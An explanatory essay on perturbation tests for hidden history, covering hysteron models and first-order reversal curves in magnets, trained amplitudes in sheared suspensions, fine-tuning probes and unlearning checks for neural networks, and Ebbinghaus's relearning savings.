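# Perturbation tests for hidden training history, from magnetic reversal curves to relearning tests

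## How a small push can reveal a past that measurements miss

In a perturbation test, researchers disturb a system slightly and measure the response to learn about the system's interior. Geophysicists apply such tests to magnetic minerals. Psychologists have long tested human memory in a similar way, by having people relearn a list they can no longer recite. Machine-learning researchers now train neural networks a little further to see how fast some behaviour returns. These tests are useful when two systems look alike on every measurement taken so far but reached that condition by different routes. The same small disturbance may then produce different responses, from which researchers can learn something about those routes.

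The microstate of a system is its full internal state, for example the direction of every magnetic unit in a sample or the value of every adjustable number in a neural network. The macrostate is the few readings that an observer takes, such as the total magnetization or a set of test scores. Physicists usually reserve "macrostate" for quantities like temperature and pressure, but here it covers whatever someone chose to measure. Many microstates normally share one macrostate. A perturbation probe is a limited, standard push used to detect hidden differences from how a system responds.

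A system has hysteresis when its state depends on how it reached its present conditions. One example is a thermostat that turns the heater on below 18 °C and off above 22 °C. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last below 18 °C or above 22 °C, so the current temperature alone is not enough to determine which.

The magnetic counterpart of that thermostat is the hysteron, an idealized two-state unit that switches up at one field and down at a lower one. *Memory formation in matter* (Keim, Paulsen and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a unit that is always up above its higher threshold and always down below its lower one, and whose state between the two depends on the driving history. In 1935 Ferenc Preisach modelled a magnet as a large collection of such units, each responding to the applied field but not to its neighbours. Real magnets are more complicated,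 but the model is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Two routes to zero magnetization

A simple example is a sample with two hysterons. The soft one switches up at a field of +1 and down at −1, and the hard one switches up at +3 and down at −3. Each hysteron counts as +1 when up and −1 when down, and the magnetization is the average of the two.

On path A, the field goes to +4, then to −2, then to 0. The first field puts both units up. The second flips the soft unit down but is too weak to flip the hard one, and nothing switches on the way back to zero. Path B reverses the signs, going to −4, then +2, then 0, which leaves the soft unit up and the hard unit down. Both samples end in zero field with zero magnetization, so they have the same macrostate even though their microstates are opposite.

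Now raise the field on each sample and read the magnetization while the field is still on.

| Field raised to | Sample A (soft down, hard up) | Sample B (soft up, hard down) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | nothing switches; magnetization 0 | nothing switches; magnetization 0 |
| +2 | soft unit switches up; magnetization 1 | nothing switches; magnetization 0 |
| +4 | soft unit switches up; magnetization 1 | hard unit switches up; magnetization 1 |

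A positive push separates the samples only if it is between +1 and +3. A weaker push moves neither unit, and a stronger one forces both samples into the same state, whatever they were before. The direction of the push also matters, since a push to −2 would leave A at zero and take B to −1. B's flat response to a push of +2 means little unless it is compared with A's jump under the same push.

The push also changes the sample. When the field returns to zero after the push to +2, A has both units up. It has lost the trace of its earlier excursion to −2, and a second push to +2 produces nothing. Keim and colleagues note that, in magnets generally, an experimenter cannot see this kind of memory without overwriting it. The push leaves B unchanged because +2 is the field at which path B last turned round, and a Preisach magnet that returns to an earlier turning point also returns to the state it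 had there. This property is called return-point memory. Solids under repeated shearing behave similarly. According to *Mechanical memories in solids, from disorder to design* (2024), small readout cycles disturb a trained sample, and a cycle of the original training size then restores it.

A tester can avoid damaging the original by pushing a copy. In *Self-organization, Memory and Learning*, Mungan, Clément and colleagues (2025) describe simulations that apply each readout strength to a fresh copy of the trained material. They add that an experimenter may have no copies and must instead apply larger and larger cycles to a single sample. A neural network is a file, so a tester can try each push on a separate copy and keep the original unchanged.

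Whether a set of readings hides anything depends on the particular system, and in this example it depends on the thresholds. Suppose one unit switched up at +1 and down at −3, and the other up at +3 and down at −1. Starting from saturation (a field strong enough to align everything), the second unit would always be the last to go up and the first to come down. Mungan and colleagues draw the transition graphs for both kinds of pair, and in the second kind the field can reach only three of the four combinations. Only one of the three has zero magnetization, so the macrostate would determine the microstate and a probe would have nothing to find.

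Real magnets show the effect. Freedberg and Dahlberg (2019), in *Effect of Demagnetization Method on Remnance Magnetization States in Metallic Ferromagnets*, brought nickel, samarium cobalt and two aluminium-nickel-cobalt alloys to zero magnetization. In one method, they saturated a sample and then applied a reversed field just strong enough to cancel the magnetization, much as on path A. In another, they applied an alternating field that slowly shrank. They also heated the nickel and the samarium cobalt until the magnetic order vanished, then let them cool in zero field. They then magnetized the samples again and recorded the magnetization that remained after each field. For every material, each method gave a distinct curve. After the reversed-field method, a push in the direction of that last field changed almost nothing until it exceeded the earlier field, as with sample B and its push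 to +2. A push the other way gave a quite different curve. Freedberg and Dahlberg attribute the details to the boundaries between magnetic regions, which move and catch on obstacles, so independent switches are only a rough model of the metal.

### The past acts only through the present state

The push to +2 detects a soft unit that is down and a hard unit that is up, not path A itself. The field of +4 matters to the response only because it left the hard unit up, and a field of +9 would have done the same. A sample that went through +9, −1.5 and 0 has the same microstate as one that followed path A, so no probe of any strength can distinguish them. In probability terms, the present microstate screens off the past, meaning that once the microstate and the push are known, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the response.

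*What Is a Macrostate?* assigns two histories to the same "causal state" if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. A probe can at best distinguish between causal states, so to draw a conclusion about history, a tester must independently know which histories lead to which states. Testers usually learn this by applying the same probe to a control, which is a matched system known to lack the history in question.

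The argument carries over to neural networks, though it takes some care to say what their full state is. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which in current language models run to billions or more. Training begins with the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. The gradient lists how steeply the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight. A gradient step then moves every weight a little way against its slope:

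new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Most training programs use a more complex rule. The common optimizer Adam stores two more numbers for each weight, the running averages of its recent gradients and of their squares. *Phase-HDC* (2026) compares the first to the velocity of a rolling ball and the second to a volume control that makes steps smaller where gradients are large or erratic.

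*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) treats training as a Markov process, meaning that its future depends on its past only through its current state. This holds only if the state includes enough information. For AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) counts the two running averages and the step counter as part of the state. If the averages are left out, the weights' movement seems to depend on the past. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, use this dependence to define memory. Under their definition, training has memory relative to the current weights and batch if earlier events still help to predict the next update. The dependence disappears by construction if the description also includes the optimizer's stored values, the order of the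 data and any other stored quantities.

"Hidden" here means hidden from the chosen measurements. Anyone who has the network's file can print every weight, whereas a single magnetic unit inside a lump of nickel is out of reach. But reading a billion weights does not show how the network will respond to more training, and the quickest way to find out is often to train it.

The optimizer's running averages also lose information about past training quickly. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give the half-life of a running average as log 0.5 / log β, where β is the fraction kept at each step. For the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the half-lives are about 7 and 700 steps. Developers usually release a model's weights without the optimizer's values, so in a test on a released model, only the weights can carry information about past training.

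### Networks that agree now and respond differently

A network with only two weights can serve as the counterpart of the two samples. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) considers a model whose output is the product of weights a and b, with loss (ab)²/2. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the product 1 and the loss 0.5. At those points, the gradient for each weight equals the value of the other weight. One plain gradient step with learning rate 0.01 takes the first pair to (0.99, 0.99), with product 0.98, and the second to (9.999, 0), with product 0. Adam narrows the gap by making the step sizes more even, and the products after one step are 0.980 and 0.899. With Adam, Kim finds that the gap between a pair starting at (c, 1/c) and one starting at (1, 1) is η(c + 1/c − 2) for learning rate η, which grows without limit as c does.

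Full-sized networks contain many pairs of weight matrices that can trade scale in this way. Kim trained a transformer (the design behind current language models) with 123.8 million weights for 10,000 steps, then reset the optimizer and made copies. In some copies, Kim multiplied one matrix in each pair by a factor and divided the other by the same factor. This changed the loss on held-out text by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more steps, the unedited copies had an average perplexity of 20.84 and the edited copies 24.62. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. When Kim regularly evened out the scales of the paired matrices during the further training, the edited copies finished at 20.85.

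This is good evidence that models with matching outputs can respond differently to the same push. But a tester who took slow improvement as a sign of different training data would have been wrong, because the edited and unedited copies had learned exactly the same things from the same data. The imbalance can also arise without a deliberate edit. Kim found that ordinary training had made the sizes of some paired matrices in Pythia 410M, a public language model, differ by a factor of up to about 6.

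Other differences in microstate do not affect any response. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the standard example, in which swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. If the optimizer's stored values are swapped too, the two versions stay equivalent throughout ordinary training.

Training uses examples in random order, so two copies of a network will drift apart even if they get the same push. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, measured how much this noise matters in small transformers that learn to add numbers modulo 97. Truong took 114 checkpoints (saved states) from 20 training runs and grouped them by training loss and the overall size of the weights. The push was to triple weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly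 at each step, for 200 steps. Truong continued training from each checkpoint in three pairs of runs. In each pair, one run got the push and the other didn't, and both saw the same examples in the same order. The response was the difference between the two runs in the logarithm of test loss after 500 steps.

After removing stable differences between runs, Truong compared the variance between checkpoints with the variance between repeats on one checkpoint. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93.4% of the total variance, so the response to a push was a repeatable property of a checkpoint. That share fell to 59% at 1,000 steps and 53% at 2,000 as chance differences between continuations accumulated, which made the test worse the longer Truong waited after the push. The groups were also coarse, and small differences in loss within a group may explain part of the spread.

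Truong then tested whether fifteen statistics of the weights, internal activity and gradients could replace the push. Within a run, these helped predict which checkpoints would respond more than others. Across runs, they seemed to improve the matching of checkpoints with similar responses by 16.1%, but 30 of 100 placebo versions, in which the relevant part of the statistics was shuffled between runs, did at least as well. Nobody has yet shown that such statistics can replace the push for this task and this small design.

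### Fine-tuning as a push, and unlearning as a reason for it

The usual push for a language model is fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained network on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A tester can set its strength through the number of gradient steps, the learning rate and the choice of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form that also restricts where the push can go. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only an addition to it:

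W + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, r is the width they share, and α sets the scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that infinitely many pairs of weights have the same product but give different gradients, and this also holds for B and A. The raw size of a gradient therefore depends on more than what the network computes.

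The macrostate of a language model consists mostly of its scores on evaluations, which are standard tests such as lists of questions with known answers. The limits of these tests matter especially in unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model without training a new one from scratch. Developers call the data whose influence they want to remove the forget set, and the data whose influence they want to keep the retain set. To produce an unlearned model, they train the original further until it does badly on questions about the forget set but still does well on the retain set.

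At least two microstates fit those scores. In one, the weights no longer hold the information. In another, they still hold it, but the model has stopped producing it. A short round of fine-tuning can distinguish these cases if a model that still holds the information recovers the answers faster than a control that never saw the forget set. Too much fine-tuning on the forget set would teach the material to any network, just as a field of +4 aligns both samples.

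## First-order reversal curves in magnets

A push of +2 was easy to choose for samples A and B because the example gave their thresholds. Nobody knows the thresholds in a real piece of magnetic rock, so physicists apply a family of pushes and work back from the responses to the units that could have produced them. The standard family for magnetic rocks is the set of first-order reversal curves (FORCs). To measure a FORC, a tester lowers the field from saturation, stops partway, and records the magnetization while raising the field again.

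### Measuring the curves

Gilbert, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstructing phase-resolved hysteresis loops from first-order reversal curves*, followed the usual protocol:

1. Apply a positive field strong enough to saturate the sample.
2. Lower the field to a chosen value, the reversal field Hr.
3. Raise the field again in steps, recording the magnetization M at each applied field H, until the sample returns to saturation.
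4. Repeat with a slightly lower reversal field, until the reversal fields cover the whole range from positive to negative saturation.

The curves are called "first-order" because the field has reversed only once since saturation. A typical set of 80 curves takes about two hours to measure, according to Zhao, Roberts and colleagues in *Magnetic domain state diagnosis using hysteresis reversal curves*.

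An ordinary hysteresis measurement, which is quicker, lowers the field to negative saturation and raises it back to positive saturation, giving a closed curve called the major loop. But materials made of different hysterons can have the same major loop. For example, suppose two samples have two hysterons each, and the magnetization is again the average of the hysterons' states. In sample 1, one hysteron switches up at +3 and down at −1, and the other switches up at +1 and down at −3. In sample 2, one switches up at +3 and down at −3, and the other switches up at +1 and down at −1. As the field falls from saturation, one hysteron in each sample flips down at −1 and the other at −3. As the field rises again, one flips up at +1 and the other at +3, so the two samples have identical major loops.

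Now stop the descent at −2. Both samples have one unit down and a magnetization of zero. In sample 1, the unit that is down needs a field of +3 to come back up, so at +2 the magnetization is still zero. In sample 2, the unit that is down comes back at +1, so at +2 the sample is fully magnetized. The readings for three reversal fields are:

| Reversal field | Sample 1 at 0 | Sample 1 at +2 | Sample 1 at +4 | Sample 2 at 0 | Sample 2 at +2 | Sample 2 at +4 |
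|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

To get from such readings to the units, analysts compute the FORC distribution. With M as a fraction of its saturation value, it is

ρ(Hr, H) = −½ ∂²M / ∂Hr ∂H

The derivative with respect to H gives the fields at which units flip up along one curve. The derivative with respect to Hr then isolates the flips that were absent from the neighbouring curve, which come from units that went down in the last small stretch of the descent. The minus sign is needed because a lower reversal field adds flips, and the factor of one half because a unit that goes from −1 to +1 changes its contribution by 2.

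The readings are two units of field apart, so differences can replace derivatives. Between +2 and +4, sample 1 gains nothing on the curve that starts at 0 and gains 1 on the curve that starts at −2. Half the difference is ½, so half of sample 1 consists of units that switch down between 0 and −2 and up between +2 and +4. This matches the unit with thresholds of −1 and +3. The same subtraction fills in the other cells.

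| | Switches up between 0 and +2 | Switches up between +2 and +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, switches down between 0 and −2 | 0 | ½ |
| Sample 1, switches down between −2 and −4 | ½ | 0 |
| Sample 2, switches down between 0 and −2 | ½ | 0 |
| Sample 2, switches down between −2 and −4 | 0 | ½ |

For each sample, every row and every column adds up to ½. Gilbert and colleagues show that the major loop contains only these totals. Summing the distribution over all values of H gives the falling branch, and summing it over all values of Hr gives the rising branch. Many different tables have the same row and column totals, so the major loop cannot distinguish the two samples.

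Analysts usually plot the distribution on a different pair of axes:

Hc = (H − Hr)/2 and Hu = (H + Hr)/2

For a single hysteron, Hc is half the distance between the thresholds and represents the unit's coercivity, or resistance to being flipped. Hu is the midpoint of the thresholds, which physicists call the interaction field or bias field because a steady field from a neighbour would move both thresholds in the same direction. Sample 1 has two units, both with coercivity 2, and their interaction fields are +1 and −1. Sample 2 has units with coercivities of 3 and 1 and no interaction field. A FORC diagram is a contour map of ρ with Hc on the horizontal axis and Hu on the vertical axis. Each ideal hysteron is a single point on it.

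Taking two derivatives amplifies the noise in the readings, so programs fit a smooth surface to a patch of readings around each point and differentiate that surface. A larger patch removes more noise but also blurs sharp peaks.

The diagram also omits the reversible part of a magnet's response, which follows the field up and down without hysteresis. Visscher (2017) explains in *FORC+* that this part contributes nothing to the second derivative, so the FORC distribution alone is not enough to rebuild the original curves. Visscher plots the reversible part separately. Gilbert and colleagues recover it from the first step of each curve, where the derivative is poorly defined because there are no readings on one side. Many analysts cut this strip off, and can also lose real units with very low coercivity.

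### From Preisach's model to maps of rocks

In Preisach's 1935 model, the magnetization is a weighted sum over the hysterons:

M = Σ w(α, β) s(α, β)

Here w(α, β) is the share of units that switch up at field α and down at field β, and s is their present state, +1 or −1. Plotting each unit at the point (α, β) shows how the model stores its past. After any sequence of fields, a staircase-shaped line separates the units that are up from those that are down, with corners at earlier turning points of the field. Saturation removes every corner, and the tester then creates exactly one before the FORC starts.

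For decades physicists lacked a good way to find w for a given material. The most common version of the model, due to Louis Néel in 1954, assumed that coercivities and interaction fields vary independently, which Zhao and colleagues call unrealistic for natural samples. In 1986 Isaak Mayergoyz showed how to derive the weights from first-order reversal curves without guessing their form.

Pike, Roberts and Verosub (1999), in *Characterizing interactions in fine magnetic particle systems using first order reversal curves*, turned first-order reversal curves into a practical method and tested it on widely dispersed magnetic particles. The method measured the strength of interactions more precisely than an established technique. It could also distinguish the average field that neighbours produce at a particle from the variation in that field between particles.

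Such a method was especially useful to geologists because, as the geophysicist Muxworthy notes, different combinations of mineral, grain size, internal stress and interaction between grains can produce the same ordinary hysteresis behaviour. Roberts, Pike and Verosub (2000), in *First-order reversal curve diagrams*, applied the method to natural samples and found that different kinds of grain had recognizably different diagrams.

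A grain's magnetic behavior depends mainly on its size. A magnetic domain is a region in which the atoms' magnetic moments point the same way. A small grain may consist of a single domain and flip as a whole, much like a hysteron. On a FORC diagram, single-domain grains produce a peak at a clearly positive coercivity. The peak is a narrow ridge along the Hc axis if the grains are too far apart to affect one another, and interactions broaden it in the Hu direction. A large grain contains many domains, and its magnetization changes as the boundaries between them move. These multidomain grains produce contours at low coercivity that spread widely up and down the Hu axis. The smallest grains are superparamagnetic, meaning heat alone flips them back and forth. They appear near zero coercivity, or not at all if they flip much faster than the measurement, because their response then has no hysteresis.

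Zhao and colleagues found a peak near 100 millitesla for a floppy disk, which contains mostly single-domain particles. For a volcanic rock from Mount Ruapehu in New Zealand, the peak was near 8 millitesla. Most of that rock's grains are of an intermediate size, at which the magnetization can curl into a vortex. *Understanding fine magnetic particle systems through use of first-order reversal curve diagrams* (2014), a review of about fifteen years of work, describes how to recognize these and several other types of particle.

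Gilbert and colleagues applied this to arrays of iron dots. Dots 52 nanometres across mostly flipped as a whole, while dots 67 nanometres across mostly flipped by forming a vortex. An array of 58-nanometre dots showed both behaviours, which a major loop combines. They reconstructed a separate loop for each behaviour by summing the FORC distribution over one feature at a time.

### Wiping-out and congruency

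Mayergoyz identified two conditions a material can meet that make it valid to interpret its FORC distribution as a population of hysterons. The first, wiping-out, is that each new extreme of the field erases the effects of earlier, smaller extremes. In the staircase picture, a higher maximum removes the corners left by lower ones. Wiping-out is closely related to return-point memory, because returning to an old turning point erases the effects of whatever happened since.

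Congruency requires all small loops between the same two field values to have the same shape and size, regardless of the field's earlier history. Sample 2 meets this requirement. When the field cycles between −2 and +2, the magnetization moves between 0 and 1 if the unit with thresholds of ±3 is up, and between −1 and 0 if it is down. The switches occur at +1 and −1 in both cases, so the second loop is the first shifted down by 1.

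Now suppose the two units interact, so that the ±3 unit adds 0.5 to the field on its partner when up and subtracts 0.5 when down. With the ±3 unit up, the partner switches at +0.5 and −1.5. With the ±3 unit down, it switches at +1.5 and −0.5. The two small loops no longer match, so congruency fails.

Wiping-out can hold despite such an interaction. As Keim and colleagues recount, James Sethna and colleagues proved in 1993 that a magnet has return-point memory whenever a unit that flips up can only push other units toward flipping up too. A magnet may therefore pass a return-point memory test and still be unsuitable for counting hysterons. According to *FORC Diagram Features of Co Particles due to Reversal by Domain Nucleation* (2022), experiments have found that congruency fails in a wide range of magnetic materials. Analysts can still calculate a FORC distribution for these materials, but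 they need another argument for what its peaks represent.

### When the peaks are not units

Interaction between just two units can make a FORC peak misleading. Suppose each unit switches at +1 and −1 when alone, and adds 0.5 to the field on the other when up and subtracts 0.5 when down. As the applied field decreases from positive saturation, the field on each unit is the applied field plus 0.5, so neither flips until the applied field reaches −1.5. When one flips, the field on the other drops to −2, so it flips immediately. As the applied field increases again, both flip at +1.5. The FORC diagram therefore has a single peak at coercivity 1.5, although each unit alone has a coercivity of 1.

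If the units oppose each other with the same strength, they flip down separately, at −0.5 and −1.5. If only the first has gone down, it comes back at +1.5. If both have gone down, one comes back at +0.5 and the other at +1.5. The diagram has two peaks at coercivity 1, with interaction fields of +0.5 and −0.5. These peaks give the correct coercivity and interaction strength, but two independent units with built-in offsets would give exactly the same diagram, as sample 1 did on a larger scale.

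The Hr axis locates flips down and the H axis locates flips up. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the measurement has no spatial resolution, so in real samples the two flips behind one peak need not belong to the same physical element. *Transition Graphs of Interacting Hysterons* (2024) gives a general model in which each unit's thresholds depend on the states of all the other units, so a full description of n units needs n × 2ⁿ switching fields. For ten units this is 10,240, compared with 20 in the Preisach model.

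The size of the resulting errors depends on the material. In *First order reversal curves and intrinsic parameter determination for magnetic materials* (2017), Ruta, Hovorka and colleagues estimated them for a simulated hard-disk film with grains about 8.5 nanometres across. They knew the true spread of switching fields because they could turn off the interactions in the simulation and read each grain's own switching field. They then ran the FORC protocol and tried to recover that spread from the curves.

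The method was accurate when the grains did not interact. Even then, heat rounded the loops of individual grains, which spread the diagram along the Hu axis, and analysts normally take such spread as a sign of interaction. When the grains interacted only through the film's average magnetization, a standard correction recovered the right value within a 5% uncertainty. With realistic forces between individual grains, the same correction underestimated the width of the distribution by up to 60%.

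The cause was the same as in the aligned pair. Neighbouring grains flipped in groups, and the curves recorded the field at which each group flipped. Ruta and colleagues confirmed this by dividing the grains into separate clusters of 4 to 500, and the errors were larger for smaller clusters. The method became accurate again when the forces favouring alignment roughly cancelled those opposing it. FORC measurements of an unfamiliar material are therefore hard to trust, since an analyst would first need to know how its grains interact.

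FORC diagrams can be hard to interpret even without interactions between particles. *FORC Diagram Features of Co Particles due to Reversal by Domain Nucleation* simulates one cobalt cube at a time. A cube with 50-nanometre edges flips as a whole and gives one peak. In a 100-nanometre cube, a reversed domain forms at one field and its boundary disappears at another, and the diagram shows several peaks spread along the Hu axis. A similar double peak in an earlier experiment on an array of metal stripes had been attributed to interaction between the stripes. The simulated cube has no neighbours, so its peaks must come from inside it. The paper concludes that FORC diagrams are "inherently ambiguous" as evidence of a sample's microstructure.

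Some diagrams have negative regions, so they can't be counts of anything. In *High-precision first-order reversal curve (FORC) functions for single-domain ferromagnets with uniaxial anisotropy*, Newell calculated the distribution for elongated single-domain grains that do not interact, and still found a negative region. Each grain's magnetization rotates a little with the field before it flips, and the rate of rotation depends on which way the grain is magnetized. The slope of a curve therefore depends on how many grains have flipped, and this dependence appears in the second derivative as if it were a population of units.

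Measurements by Zhao and colleagues support this explanation. Their ordinary diagram of the floppy disk had a negative region, which disappeared when they repeated the protocol but switched the field off before each reading to let the reversible rotation relax. Newell also derived a test of the Preisach model for a given sample. A tester can measure a second set of curves, starting from negative saturation and lowering the field after each reversal. The distributions from the two sets agree only if the model correctly describes the sample's hysteresis.

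One alternative is to fit a physical model of the grains instead of using hysterons. Ruta and colleagues did this for their simulated film and recovered the right distribution even where the FORC method had failed, but it took a lot of computation. Pei, Williams and colleagues, in *FORCINN*, used machine learning to make this kind of inversion fast. They started with simulated curves for more than a thousand grains of magnetite, a common magnetic iron oxide. The grains ranged from 45 to 400 nanometres in size and were elongated to various degrees. They combined these curves in different proportions to produce 400,000 training examples. Their neural networks took the magnetization and its derivatives as image-like grids and learned to output one histogram of grain sizes and one of grain shapes.

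Pei and colleagues then tried the networks on five real samples whose grains had been measured under a microscope. For lava from the Hekla volcano in Iceland, the predicted mean size was 111 nanometres and the measured mean was 88. For lava from Vesuvius, the predicted mean was 147 and the measured mean was 174. The networks did much worse on a magnetite powder, predicting 222 nanometres when the measured mean was 386. Many of the powder's grains were larger than any in the training data, and they interacted with each other, unlike the simulated grains.

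These results are promising for basalt, but they probably overstate the method's accuracy a little. Pei and colleagues trained several networks and reported the one that best matched the microscope data, using one network for the four natural samples and another for the powder. Someone with only a FORC measurement could not choose a network this way. Replacing the assumption that grains behave like hysterons with a detailed simulation of each grain is a real improvement, but the networks still depend on the assumptions that the grains are magnetite and do not affect one another.

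### What saturation erases

Every curve in the protocol begins with saturation, which erases the sample's magnetic history. Samples A and B consist of the same two units, so they are identical after saturation and produce identical FORC diagrams. A standard FORC measurement can therefore show what a material is made of, but not the sequence of fields the sample experienced before the test.

The measurement can still reveal other kinds of history if they changed the material itself. Heating a film of iron, copper and platinum turns part of it into a magnetically harder crystal, and Gilbert and colleagues could distinguish the hard and soft parts after saturating the film. In sediments, researchers commonly read a narrow ridge along the Hc axis as a sign of magnetic crystals that bacteria once made, which the fields used in the measurement do not remove.

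If the Preisach model holds, the diagram also shows how much history a material could store. To apply a rule from Mungan and colleagues, we number the units in the order they switch up, then list those numbers in the order the units switch back down. The number of states that the field can reach from saturation equals the number of increasing sequences we can pick from the list without reordering it, counting the empty sequence. Sample 2 gives the list 1, 2 and has four reachable states, while sample 1 gives 2, 1 and has only three. For ten units, the number ranges from 11 to 1,024, depending only on the order of the thresholds. A FORC diagram gives the thresholds but does not show which of the reachable states the sample was in when it arrived at the laboratory.

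To learn about that state, a tester has to start from the sample as found. Keim and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated Preisach magnet of 50,000 hysterons. They cycled the field over a shrinking range, so that each loop lay inside the previous one, and then raised it steadily without saturating the magnet first. The slope of the magnetization curve jumped each time the field passed an earlier upper turning point, so the jumps gave the field values of those points. A downward sweep would have revealed the lower turning points instead, so a single sweep recovers half of the record.

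### The shaking amplitude that a suspension remembers

In the simulated magnet, the thresholds are properties of the material, and its history only determines which units are up. In a suspension of particles in liquid, repeated driving can create a new threshold. Paulsen, Keim and Nagel (2014), in *Multiple transient memories in experiments on sheared non-Brownian suspensions*, filled the gap between two upright cylinders with acrylic beads about a tenth of a millimetre wide, in a thick liquid of the same density. Turning the inner cylinder shears the mixture. The strain is roughly the distance one wall moves relative to the other, divided by the width of the gap.

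Paulsen and colleagues first mixed the beads by turning the cylinder fully once or twice. They then sheared the suspension from strain 0 to strain 1.6 and back, 100 times. In a liquid this thick, a bead returns to its starting point after each cycle unless it collides with another bead. Over about 30 cycles, the beads settled into positions where they no longer disturbed one another, and photographs taken once per cycle stopped changing.

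For the read-out, they applied single cycles of increasing size and compared photographs taken before and after each one. The beads returned almost exactly to their places until the strain passed 1.6, and beyond that they scattered much more. A freshly mixed control suspension showed no such jump. Training at strains of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 moved the jump to the corresponding strain. The beads and liquid were the same each time, so the position of the jump must come from the training, which is the information that a standard FORC measurement erases. Paulsen and colleagues also got a simpler read-out to work. After ten cycles at a strain of 1.44, they sheared the suspension steadily in one direction, and the stress rose sharply at 1.44.

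However, the suspension does not keep a full record. Paulsen and colleagues trained it with a repeating pattern of one cycle to a strain of 2.0 followed by four cycles to 1.2. After four rounds, the average of 48 experiments showed a jump at both strains. With more rounds, the jump at 1.2 faded into the background, even though most of the cycles still went to 1.2. Once the beads avoid collisions all the way up to 2.0, nothing distinguishes 1.2 from any other strain below 2.0. The absence of a jump at 1.2 therefore does not show that the suspension was never sheared to that amplitude.

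Disturbing the beads slightly during training preserved the smaller memory. When Paulsen and colleagues paused for eight minutes after each cycle, the beads drifted slightly and never settled completely. Both jumps were still present after eight rounds, whereas without the pauses the jump at 1.2 had disappeared by then.

The mixing step before such an experiment also leaves a trace. Padamata and Keim (2025), in *Memories of amplitude and direction coexist and compete in non-Brownian suspensions*, erased earlier memories by shearing a similar suspension steadily in one direction for several minutes. If they then continued in the same direction, the viscosity did not change, but if they reversed, it fell by about 20% before gradually recovering. The suspension had acquired a memory of the direction of the erasing shear. Saturation similarly erases a magnet's earlier history and leaves it fully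 magnetized in a known direction.

Padamata and Keim then added back-and-forth training at amplitudes of 0.6 or 1.4 and read the suspension out by shearing it in each direction. Each read-out showed both the trained amplitude and the direction of the erasing shear, because the viscosity rose most steeply near the trained amplitude and was lower overall when the read-out ran against the erasing shear. The amplitude signal was also weaker in that direction, so a tester who sheared only one way could underestimate it. At training amplitudes near 1.6, the memory of the erasing direction disappeared and the suspension responded almost equally to shear in either direction. At larger amplitudes, the suspension instead retained the direction of the last stroke, and the trained amplitude could no longer be read.

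## Savings in relearning, in people and in early neural networks

More than a century before Paulsen and colleagues sheared a suspension to find its trained amplitude, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory by learning forgotten material again. In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus describes a poem that someone learns by heart and then leaves alone for half a year. No effort of recall brings it back, so a recall test finds nothing. But learning the poem again takes noticeably fewer repetitions than it did at first. Psychologists call the reduction savings:

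savings = (L − Lt) / L

L is the time or number of repetitions needed to learn the material at first, and Lt is the time or number needed to relearn it after a delay t. Someone who needs 30 repetitions at first and 21 a week later has savings of (30 − 21)/30, or 30%.

Ebbinghaus was the only subject of these experiments. He learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables, which vary less in meaning than lines of verse. In most of the 163 tests, he learned eight lists until he had recited each twice without error, then relearned them to the same standard after a fixed interval. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject, who spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists. They compared the results with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

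| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

All four people forgot a lot in the first hours and much less after that. Dros's savings at 31 days were unusually low, at 4.1%. Dros had learned all the 31-day lists near the start of the experiment, and the time Dros needed to learn a new list rose by about 2.7 seconds a day over the next 75 days. By the time Dros relearned the 31-day lists, learning any list took longer. Correcting for this raises the figure to 13.7%, which is still well below the others.

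### What to compare relearning with

The savings formula compares a learner today with the same learner some time ago, so a change in the learner's speed, such as Dros's slowdown, biases the result. Practice biases it the other way. Murre and Chessa (2022) recount in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* that people get better at learning nonsense syllables as they go, so they would relearn any list faster, even one they had completely forgotten. This is one reason psychologists largely gave up the method.

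Ebbinghaus already makes a better comparison in his passage about the poem. Relearning the poem takes fewer repetitions than the same person would now need to learn a new, similar poem of the same length. The new poem is a control because the learner is equally practised and tired for both.

Relearning of a forgotten language has to be compared with how other people learn it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, cite studies of Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands, who have no conscious memory of Korean but relearn its sound distinctions unusually quickly. However, the adoptees in Sweden did worse on Korean grammar than Swedes who had not been adopted.

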